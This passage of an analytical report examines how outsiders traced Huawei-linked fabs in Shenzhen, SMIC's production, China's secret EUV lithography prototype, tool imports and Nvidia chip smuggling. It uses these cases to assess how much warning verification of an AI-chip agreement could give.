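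Fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, and those in China took 701 days, according to John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021). Advanced plants can take much longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

Analysts also have far fewer fabs to check than data centers. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, expected construction to start on 18 new fabs worldwide in 2025, three of them in China. Suppose one of twenty candidate fabs is covert and analysts have a test with a likelihood ratio of 18, as in the data center example. A flagged fab would then have nearly a 50 percent chance of being the covert one, compared with less than 2 percent for a flagged data center.

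Satellite images alone cannot show whether a factory makes AI processors or car chips, because both kinds of factory have much the same halls, water plants and gas towers. The likelihood ratio of an exterior image for distinguishing them is probably not much above 1.

### Tracing the plants to Huawei

The first public sign came in November 2020, before the Shenzhen plants existed, when the Los Angeles Times (2020) carried a report that Huawei was planning a chip plant in China. Engineers and executives familiar with the project said the plant would start with 45-nanometer chips, a technology that leading companies had adopted 15 years earlier. (These numbers are labels for generations of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are newer.) Huawei hoped to reach 20 nanometers by late 2022, which would be enough for most of its 5G equipment. The report described Huawei's goals, but it would not have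 led anyone to the Shenzhen sites.

In December 2022, American officials put Pengxinwei (PXW), the owner of one of those sites, on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without a license. They cited a risk that PXW would pass goods to a company already on the list. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that a former Huawei executive founded PXW.

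In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs with an estimated $30 billion from the state, according to Business Today's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023). Mobile World Live adds that the network had at least two existing plants and three under construction. The association said that Huawei registered them under other companies' names, which could let it buy American equipment indirectly. The group's members, which include TSMC, Intel and ASML, had commercial reasons to complain about a subsidized rival, but they also see orders and inquiries that journalists do not.

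Corporate registries helped connect the plants to one another. Sinocities, a newsletter on Chinese cities, found that the registry lists SiCarrier, a maker of chip tools, as wholly owned by Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group. The group, an investment company owned by the city, also owns the memory maker SwaySure, PXW, and Pensun, a chipmaker formerly called Pengxinxu.

Shared ownership is weak evidence of Huawei's involvement, since a city fund can back many unrelated companies. Tsai and Li cite a count in which the Shenzhen fund had financed 12 chip supply firms, three of them chipmakers tied to Huawei. Stronger evidence came from the companies' staff. Former Huawei managers ran several of the companies, and an industry insider told Korean media that even the factory workers referred to Huawei as the operator. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, describes fabs built for Huawei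 and staffed by Huawei's own employees.

Building contractors also provided evidence of the plants. Few companies can fit out a cleanroom or install its chemical supply lines, and they tend to work for many customers. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese firms of this kind were helping to build the plants, and its reporters had visited a site to check.

A year later the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which studies American competition with China, wrote to ask the Commerce Department to cut off Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao. Some of their evidence was thin. The sources footnoted for SwaySure's ties to Huawei are a forum post and a question-and-answer page hosted by the Chinese search company Baidu. But the department presumably had better sources, and it put all three companies on the Entity List that December. It also listed SiCarrier,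 with "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of its aliases.

The Financial Times published the most detailed public account in May 2025. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the newspaper's main finding, that Huawei was the key player behind three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Reporters spoke to people familiar with the matter, visited the area and obtained satellite images. The factories shared a distinctive style, which suggested a common client. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, satellite images from Planet Labs show that construction had been under way since 2022.

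TecnoAndroid reports that Huawei ran one of the three sites itself and intended to make 7-nanometer phone and AI chips there. SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the other two, where construction finished in 2024. Huawei denied links to the two start-ups, but the market research firm TrendForce describes SiCarrier as a spin-off from a Huawei laboratory.

By then, anyone with access to satellite images could see the buildings, but outsiders still disagreed about which companies ran them. Tsai and Li's sources thought the plant that the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. Tsai and Li also report a claim that Huawei controlled 11 fabs through seven companies, but their own breakdown of the fabs in production adds up to nine.

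### The bridge between two SMIC buildings

Until its own plants are ready, Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), describes two SMIC buildings that American rules treated as separate factories. One was on the Entity List because it worked on advanced processors. The other, which SMIC said made older types of chip, could import nearly any machine except a few tightly controlled types such as EUV scanners.

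A *wafer bridge*, an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track, carried wafers between the two buildings' cleanrooms. A wafer from the listed building could cross the bridge, be processed on a machine that the listed building was not allowed to buy, and return. Patel and colleagues conclude that the two buildings were one fab for production purposes.

They could see the bridge but not what moved across it, and they infer the sharing largely from how convenient it would be. Large chipmakers often connect neighboring fabs, as Intel has done in Arizona, so a bridge is poor evidence of cheating, but it does show that the owner could cheat without outsiders noticing. This is a reason for an agreement on AI chips to have inspectors treat connected buildings as one site, whatever the owner declares.

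A bridge isn't necessary. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, and that a new Pensun fab stood next to an SMIC plant. A company could also have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later, or relabel its manufacturing process. In 2022 the United States restricted equipment for an advanced memory process at the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. In 2023 American officials adopted a new way of measuring the process that put it outside the restriction, and CXMT began calling it 19 nanometers instead of 17 or 18.5.

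Patel and colleagues recommend treating all Chinese fabs as interchangeable because they assume nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country. That is sensible when inspectors have no access. Keyholders with regular access to production lines could be less strict, but they would still have to account for every machine in the neighborhood, not only those in declared AI fabs.

### Taking the chips apart

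Outsiders can also learn about a fab from its products. In a *teardown*, analysts take a device apart to find out who made its chips and by what process. They strip the packaging from a processor to expose the *die*, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Then they look for markings, measure the smallest features under an electron microscope, and compare the results with chips from known makers.

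The best-known teardown followed the launch of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. Huawei did not explain where the phone's processor came from. According to Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back*, TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, had a phone in its Ottawa offices less than a week after it went on sale. The firm found a newly made processor with features characteristic of SMIC. IET, the news service of a British engineering institution, reported that SMIC had used a 7-nanometer process, which surprised many analysts.

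In December 2020, SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, wrote in a resignation letter, later published in the press, that the company had finished developing a 7-nanometer process and could begin trial production the following April. By July 2021, a small company was selling cryptocurrency-mining machines that contained 7-nanometer SMIC chips. TechInsights identified those chips in July 2022, about a year after they went on sale. Anyone who had taken Liang's letter seriously would have expected SMIC to make such chips well before TechInsights found them.

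A teardown also doesn't show how many chips a fab can make, how many of them work, or which building they came from. It is hard to tell from a chip which machines made it. Outsiders learned from people familiar with the matter that American equipment had helped make the Mate 60 Pro's processor. Koc and Hawkins (2024) cited these people in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, about six months after the phone's launch.

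Teardowns are better at settling rumors. When Huawei launched a laptop in May 2025, many people expected its processor to be SMIC's first 5-nanometer chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* reports that the processor was made with the same process as the chip in the 2023 phone. SMIC's next process appeared that December in another Huawei phone. TechInsights called it China's most advanced chipmaking to date, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025), and SemiAnalysis notes that SMIC did this without EUV machines. Tsai and Li had earlier reported that at least five Huawei-linked fabs could already go beyond 7 nanometers. That claim is hard to credit without a product from those fabs to examine.

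News emerged in October 2024 that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip that Chinese companies were ordering by 2023, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei for four years. Every chip design needs its own masks, so a manufacturer can match a die to the customer who ordered it. This one matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC told the American government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei had obtained advanced wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms because TSMC's checks on its customers were weak.

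Analysts could examine these chips because Huawei sold them. If a state kept its ungoverned chips in its own data centers, outsiders could not buy a sample and would have to wait for a theft, a defector or a resale. Even then, the chip would show only that the production line already worked.

### A military chip project in the American budget

The United States has its own sensitive chip project, Secure Enclave, meant to give the military and intelligence agencies a protected domestic source of advanced chips. The public learned about it mostly because officials had to decide who would pay for it. In November 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel was the leading candidate to build the facilities, at a cost of several billion dollars. In March 2024 Congress set aside $3.5 billion for the program in a spending law. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had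 dropped a plan to contribute $2.5 billion, which left the Commerce Department to cover the cost.

The government announced an award to Intel of up to $3 billion that September. In August 2025, the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and paid for part of it with $3.2 billion in Secure Enclave money. Outsiders therefore knew the program's name, approximate cost and likely contractor before the contract existed. They still don't know which chips the military will order or exactly where Intel will make them.

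A state without a critical press or an independent legislature would reveal less. Most of the money for the Shenzhen plants went through companies owned by local governments, so no public budget listed Huawei's fabs. Even so, Chinese media cited in the House committee's letter described PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu as pillars of the city's chip industry. Local officials have reasons to boast about large investments, and a national government that wanted secrecy would have to stop them.

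### Could a state hide a fab altogether?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible in the coming years, but they give no figures for fabs. Figures from TSMC, McKinsey and VerWey mostly support that view, since a full-sized fab has tens of thousands of square meters of cleanroom, draws up to 100 megawatts and takes about two years to build. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It also describes the AI chip supply chain as hard to replicate secretly.

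But these figures describe commercial fabs, which are large partly because large fabs make cheaper chips. A government that cared little about cost could accept a smaller fab. Chipmakers develop new processes on research lines, and a research center makes a good cover for a small fab. Tsai and Li count ten Huawei research sites in three cities, some so large that many analysts believe they also do limited manufacturing.

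A state might also try to build underground, as Iran did at Natanz and Fordow. A buried fab would still have to expel heat and exhaust and take in a constant supply of gases and chemicals. No underground fab for advanced chips is publicly known to have been built.

Complexity is probably a bigger obstacle to a secret fab than size. Huawei has had tens of billions of dollars, the support of several city governments and no need to hide its construction sites. Yet its most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, according to Epoch AI. If an open effort on that scale cannot match the H100, a secret one is unlikely to do better. A state that could make do with weaker chips would have an easier task, and Koopmanschap and Barten concede that covert fabs become feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. They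 argue that hidden data centers would be the more urgent problem by then, because a data center is smaller than the fab that supplies it.

A known factory could still hide a secret production line. In 2026 Dawn carried a report that Huali, part of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, had begun research on 7-nanometer chips the year before at its existing Fab 6. SiCarrier was among the suppliers that helped. The report's sources declined to be named because the information was not meant to be public, and the companies did not comment. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's 7-nanometer process, but notes that many details are unknown.

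If the report is right, an old fab gained an advanced process, and satellite analysts are not known to have noticed any change. Hua Hong had no obligation to announce the process, and ordinary commercial secrecy was enough to keep it hidden for months. North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon had also gone unnoticed in a similar way.

Satellites and trade data are probably enough to find a new fab of commercial size, but an agreement should also help keyholders find out what the fab makes. For that, they would need inspectors on the production line, records of the fab's masks and machines, or informants. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal would halt production at any fab that cannot be tracked, which would deal with the problem if a state agreed to it before it had plants to hide.

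### Where the plants stood in late 2026

By 2026, Huawei's partner fabs had become a fairly open part of Chinese industrial policy. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) describes a national expansion that includes SMIC, Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) reports that Huawei, SwaySure and the government are to build a memory plant together in Shenzhen. A year earlier, Huawei had denied links to SwaySure. The plant is meant to secure memory for Huawei's AI chips, according to *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure*.

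The plants had not yet given China an independent supply of advanced AI chips. Stan (2026) wrote in late November, in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, that the country still lacked the most advanced chipmaking equipment and was trying to develop its own. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

Despite several years of scrutiny by governments and journalists, outsiders still do not know where Huawei gets all of that memory, a key component of a product on open sale. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), Huawei ships its own brand of HBM but has not named a source, and no Chinese manufacturer makes HBM in volume yet. Huawei could be using old stock, foreign dies in new packaging, or a production line that nobody has identified.

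The dates below treat the Shenzhen plants as one project, whose aim is to supply complete AI chips without foreign manufacturers.

| Project | First trace | Confident identification | Completion | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen | 2022, as construction began | December 2022 for PXW, December 2024 for the wider group | Not by late 2026, on public evidence | At least 2 years |
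| SMIC's first 7-nanometer chips | December 2020, Liang's letter | July 2022 | July 2021 at the latest | None, about a year late |
| TSMC-made dies in Huawei's AI chips | 2023 at the latest, when customers were ordering the chips | October 2024 | 2023 at the latest | None, about a year late |
| Hua Hong's 7-nanometer line | Unclear, work began in 2025 | Not confirmed, press reports in 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

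The two years of warning in Shenzhen came more from the difficulty of making chips than from the investigators' speed. Construction began in 2022. On the average Chinese schedule of 701 days, the plants would have met their goal by the start of December 2024, just before the United States listed the wider group. The industry association's warning in August 2023 would then have come three to fifteen months before they met it.

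## China's lithography prototype: recruitment, parts and tool imports

Huawei's partner fabs have buildings and money but no EUV machine. Dutch export rules have kept ASML from selling one to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers instead use *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) lithography, an older method that prints with longer-wavelength light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. A fab can reach 7 nanometers with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips.

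In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. This is probably the closest known case to one step of a covert rebuild, since a state was hiding work on a tool that foreigners refused to sell it. China was also openly pursuing self-sufficiency, so outsiders had an innocent explanation for almost everything they could see.

### The machine in Shenzhen

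Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. They said a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and mirrors then focus the light. The prototype could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip.

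ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team tried to match that size and failed, then built a much larger machine to get more power. It filled nearly a whole factory floor. The team's biggest difficulty was getting optics as good as those of Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML.

The Chinese government ran the project, and Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. A state optics institute in Changchun worked out how to get the light into the machine's optical system. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML, which had no working machine to copy, took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

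One veteran ASML engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the recruits were building, or even that they were there. Huawei kept its chip teams apart, so few employees knew the scope of the work. Many employees slept on site during the week, and the company restricted phone access for the most sensitive teams.

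These precautions seem to have worked for years. Reuters reported on the prototype most of a year after the team had finished it, and its information came from people who knew the project rather than from satellite images or trade records. A satellite analyst would find very little evidence of a single machine inside an ordinary-looking building.

### What outsiders could have noticed earlier

In 2019, China began aggressively recruiting chip experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home, according to government policy documents that Reuters found. Two Chinese nationals working for ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. The project favored recently retired Chinese-born engineers because they had the knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints.

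Retirees are also harder to track. A former employee with no new job to announce can move abroad without attracting attention, and European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to follow people after they leave. One retired engineer dropping out of touch is weak evidence of secret recruitment, but a group of light-source and optics specialists all disappearing from professional networks within a year or two would be much stronger evidence, because few ordinary causes would affect so many people in one narrow field. No one is publicly known to have counted such disappearances before December 2025.

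Some of the people involved worked openly. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, led a team at a state optics institute in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 the Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, and research grants of up to 4 million yuan. During the Second World War, Flyorov inferred a secret project from missing physics papers. In this case researchers were publishing more, and the secret was that the pieces had been assembled into a prototype.

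Patents are also a delayed source, because patent offices generally publish an application about 18 months after it is filed. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, applied for a patent on an EUV light generator and machine in March 2023, and the application became public in September 2024. Over a project of six years or more, that delay still leaves time for a warning. But a reader would have learned from the applications only that Chinese researchers were making progress on components.

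The parts purchases were more ambiguous. The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to two of the sources. Around 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk, and earned a bonus when they succeeded.

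Some of this market was public, since Alibaba's auction site listed older ASML equipment as late as October 2025. Ordinary chipmakers also buy used machines, but a buyer would look more suspicious if it wanted only the optics or the wafer stage, or if it bought a whole machine and never arranged to have it installed.

In April 2025, Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of technology companies. The same month, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. The prototype was already running by then, though he may still be right about a machine that can mass-produce chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a prominent China watcher who suggested the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Whether it was one depends on what the Dutch services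 knew and chose not to publish.

A Dutch government-funded study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies has since recommended stricter staff vetting at sites such as ASML's (James, 2026, *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*). Vetting might stop an employee from stealing documents, but it would do less to stop an engineer who retires honestly from accepting a job offer a year later.

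### What has emerged since

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China. ASML denied it, arguing that a 180-ton machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved, let alone run, without its knowledge (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). American officials declined to show any evidence, citing its sensitivity, so outsiders could not assess either claim.

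*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that access to a complete machine could speed up the copying of components and reveal some design choices. It would not supply the experience of making thousands of interdependent processes work together, or the suppliers and maintenance skills needed to keep them working. This is a good reason to expect a long delay between a prototype and useful production, though the project recruited ASML veterans to bring in some of the missing experience.

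China's effort became more open in October 2026. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is three to five years from mass production according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. A weak source requires long exposures, so a fab using one would produce few wafers a day.

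In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviews South Korean experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suggest that developers are publicizing prototypes to attract funding, and that Beijing may hope to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. If so, outsiders can't reliably judge the secret work from the publicized prototypes, since it may be far more advanced or not much better.

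China has moved faster on the older technology, immersion DUV. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making the machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the company as Aishengna, which absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier.

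Aishengna had no website and had disclosed nothing about its work. But it had been in the corporate registry since August 2023, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan and only two shareholders, both state-owned. Corporate and recruitment records also showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng. An analyst already watching Yuliangsheng could have found the connection without a source inside either company.

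*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that in June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. Five machines don't refute that forecast. ASML makes 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), and JP Morgan analysts said a handful of machines is far from reliable high-volume manufacturing. A covert rebuild might not need high volume, though, and keyholders who planned around the forecast date could miss one that relied on smaller-scale production.

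### What customs records show

When a chipmaking tool crosses a border, the exporter and the importer each file a declaration that gives its product code, value, quantity and the country it is shipped to or from. Customs services add up these declarations and usually publish monthly totals without company names. The first six digits of the code are the same in most countries. Machines for making chips come under heading 8486. China's longer codes separate lithography machines from plasma etchers, which carve patterns into the wafer, and deposition tools, which coat it with thin films.

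Analysts can compare two countries' trade records, for example Dutch exports to China and Chinese imports from the Netherlands. The totals rarely match. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out. A machine that leaves in December may arrive in January, and one that travels through Singapore may be listed under a different partner country in each set of records. For lithography, comparing the number of machines works better than comparing values, because each machine costs tens of millions of dollars and even a small difference is worth explaining.

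One country's export figures can badly understate how much a buyer is getting. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts American exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $4.2 billion in 2024. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP says China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies account for much of the difference, but those toolmakers also include the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. American toolmakers ship some machines from factories in other countries, and the Congressional Research Service's figure excludes sales through third markets.

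Stockpiling appears in trade data when buyers expect a restriction. The Netherlands tightened its controls on DUV machines from September 2023, but ASML could still ship some under existing licenses until the end of the year. That December, Chinese customs recorded $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands, about eleven times the figure a year earlier, according to Bloomberg. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that China has apparently stockpiled hundreds of modern ASML machines.

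Over the same period, American exports of these tools to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.4 billion in 2023. Someone who followed only American records would have concluded that China was buying less.

More recent figures suggest that China's purchases from abroad have slowed. Japan's shipments of chipmaking equipment to China declined in 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (2026). China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, but that total includes EUV machines, so the share is not comparable with the 70 percent for DUV alone. Chinese buyers may have stockpiled enough equipment, switched to local tools or run into tighter controls, and customs totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

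A state planning a covert rebuild would probably buy its foreign machines before it joined an agreement. The purchases would still be legal, and outsiders could attribute them to fear of export controls.

### Telling a working fab from a stockpile

Unlike tools in storage, a working fab needs regular deliveries of supplies. The most useful to track are those a buyer can't store for long. *Photoresist*, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern during printing, usually keeps for less than a year even when chilled, so repeated orders suggest that someone is printing wafers. Gases keep longer, but DUV lasers need regular refills of a neon mixture, and deposition tools need other gases to clean their chambers.

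| Trace | What it suggests | How a state could avoid or explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk purchase of machines | A stockpile, unless a fab is ready for them | Point to expected export controls |
| Spare parts | A working fab if orders continue for years | Buy parts in advance or strip old machines |
| Photoresist | A working fab | Use a domestic supplier or a declared fab's orders |
| Specialty gases | A working fab if deliveries are steady | Make them at home, as China can |
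| Masks | A new chip design, but not how many chips | Make masks in-house |
| Maintenance visits | Machines being installed or in use | Train its own engineers |

Customs records are less helpful for materials than for machines. Fabs use photoresist in small volumes, and photoresist shares a customs heading with other photographic chemicals. Suppliers' sales records would show more, especially since Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist. A country with no declared EUV machine has little use, outside research, for EUV photoresist or the blank plates used to make EUV masks, so a steady order for either would be strong evidence of an undeclared machine.

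Maintenance once gave foreign toolmakers a regular view inside Chinese fabs, because advanced machines need replacement parts, software updates and visiting engineers. ASML cites this dependence to argue that nobody could run one of its EUV machines in secret. The argument is weaker for DUV machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines using secondhand components and engineers from other companies. The upgrades were enough to sustain 7-nanometer production of phone and AI chips.

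Government inspectors have had trouble checking where tools end up. American officials must get permission from the Chinese authorities before a visit, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort them. That delay would give a fab time to move a machine, particularly if it had a connected building next door.

### When tools no longer cross a border

China would recruit lithography engineers, subsidize toolmakers and stock up on foreign machines whether or not it was planning a covert rebuild. At present, most of the traces in this case therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they are about equally likely either way, and collecting more of them would generally add little evidence. But under an agreement, a state would have to declare its fabs and tools, and keyholders could look for traces that the declarations didn't explain.

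Keyholders would need a very accurate count of lithography machines. ASML's NXT:1980i, a common immersion machine, can expose about 275 wafers an hour. At half that speed, it would make roughly 100,000 exposures a month. If each 7-nanometer wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, about four machines could process 10,000 wafers a month. In a country with 400 such machines, a counting error of 1 percent would be enough to hide those four. Keyholders would have to record serial numbers and inspect the machines, because totals from trade data would never be that precise.

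Domestically made tools don't appear in trade data. Chinese-made equipment accounted for about 35 percent of the tools installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). By sales value, the share was about 23 percent (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*), presumably because the most expensive machines are still foreign.

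Customs data will become less useful for some tools sooner than for others. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025 in etching, deposition and ion implantation, which embeds atoms in the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas, and Chinese toolmakers lost share in every major category of packaging and testing tools. Analysts with limited time should probably concentrate on imports of lithography and packaging equipment, which would be the hardest for a state to replace in a secret rebuild.

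A machine that is mostly Chinese can still depend on a few imported parts. SMEE claims to source more than 90 percent of the key components in its main lithography systems at home, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but the remaining parts may be the hardest to make. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the DUV machine Yuliangsheng helped develop uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. A lens is easier to smuggle than a scanner, but Zeiss would have a good chance of tracing one of its own lenses if inspectors could get near the machine.

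Aarne and Petrie's proposed register of machines on production lines would work better if it began at the toolmaker's factory. Aishengna plans 20 machines for 2027, few enough for inspectors to count each one as it leaves the factory. Counting would get harder as output grew, so it would help keyholders to start early.

### The dates for each machine

Whether outsiders learned of the EUV project in time depends on what counts as completing it. They learned too late if completion means a prototype that generates light, but if it means a machine that makes working chips, they had two to five years of warning on the project's own timetable, and more if the South Korean experts are right.

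The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a prototype of the DUV machines. The public learned of production ten months later, when the first deliveries were only months away.

| Project | First trace | Confident identification | Completion | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV prototype | 2020 at the latest, when Huawei approached ASML staff | December 2025 | Early 2025 | None, most of a year late |
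| Working chips from the EUV prototype | As above | December 2025 | Planned for 2028, more likely 2030 or later | At least 2 years |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | August 2023, when Aishengna registered | September 2025 for the prototype, July 2026 for production | First deliveries planned for 2026 | About a year from the prototype report, months from the production report |

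## Smuggled Nvidia chips: what purchase and shipping records reveal

A state that can't yet make good AI chips can try to buy them through middlemen. Chinese buyers have done so since October 2022, when the United States began requiring licenses to export the most advanced chips to China. Researchers have searched tenders, shipping records and company registries for traces of this trade, and have estimated its total size. Chip smuggling is therefore one of the few parts of a covert rebuild where we can compare what outsiders found with an estimate of the total.

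### Tenders and shipments

*Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate ownership records. The government records include procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, under which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were typically a small part of a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional companies without Nvidia credentials.

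C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives examples of Chinese institutions seeking restricted chips. A state-owned telecoms institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. Some of these chips may have entered China before the controls took effect, so a tender is better evidence of demand for restricted chips than of smuggling.

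Searching tenders is slow because few of them are relevant. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an August 2024 New York Times article and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Costello (2026), writing for the corporate data company WireScreen, used a narrower set of about 3,800 military and government records. Tom's Hardware reports that about 500 of these, or one in eight, showed military units seeking Nvidia hardware. The records begin in 2019, so some of the requests were legal at the time.

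Military buyers often named Nvidia products in notices on official procurement sites. They had little reason to be discreet, because selling these chips is not illegal inside China. A state that wanted to hide a rebuild could stop publishing such notices. Outsiders might notice the gap, as Flyorov noticed the missing physics papers, but they would learn little from it about what the state was buying.

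The trade data was more detailed than the monthly customs totals that analysts use for chipmaking tools. Commercial data firms sell records of individual shipments from some countries, including the names of the exporter and importer. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

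Tracing chips through these records takes time. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found that a Vietnamese company with links to a Chinese one had sent six shipments of A100s to a Hong Kong firm in July and October 2024. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total. The group published its findings in May 2025, seven to ten months after the chips were sent.

At $25,000 per chip, roughly the price in one smuggling case, the 50 shipments would have contained about 540 chips. That is less than 0.1% of the best available estimate of all smuggling. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. A search for "Nvidia" will miss a server labeled as tea. Shipping records can reveal routes and front companies, but they are a poor measure of how many chips are smuggled.

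### Megaspeed's missing or uncounted chips

Some suspicious buyers don't try to hide their imports. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Thairath reports that these figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which American rules generally allow. Investigators wanted to know whether all the chips had stayed in Southeast Asia.

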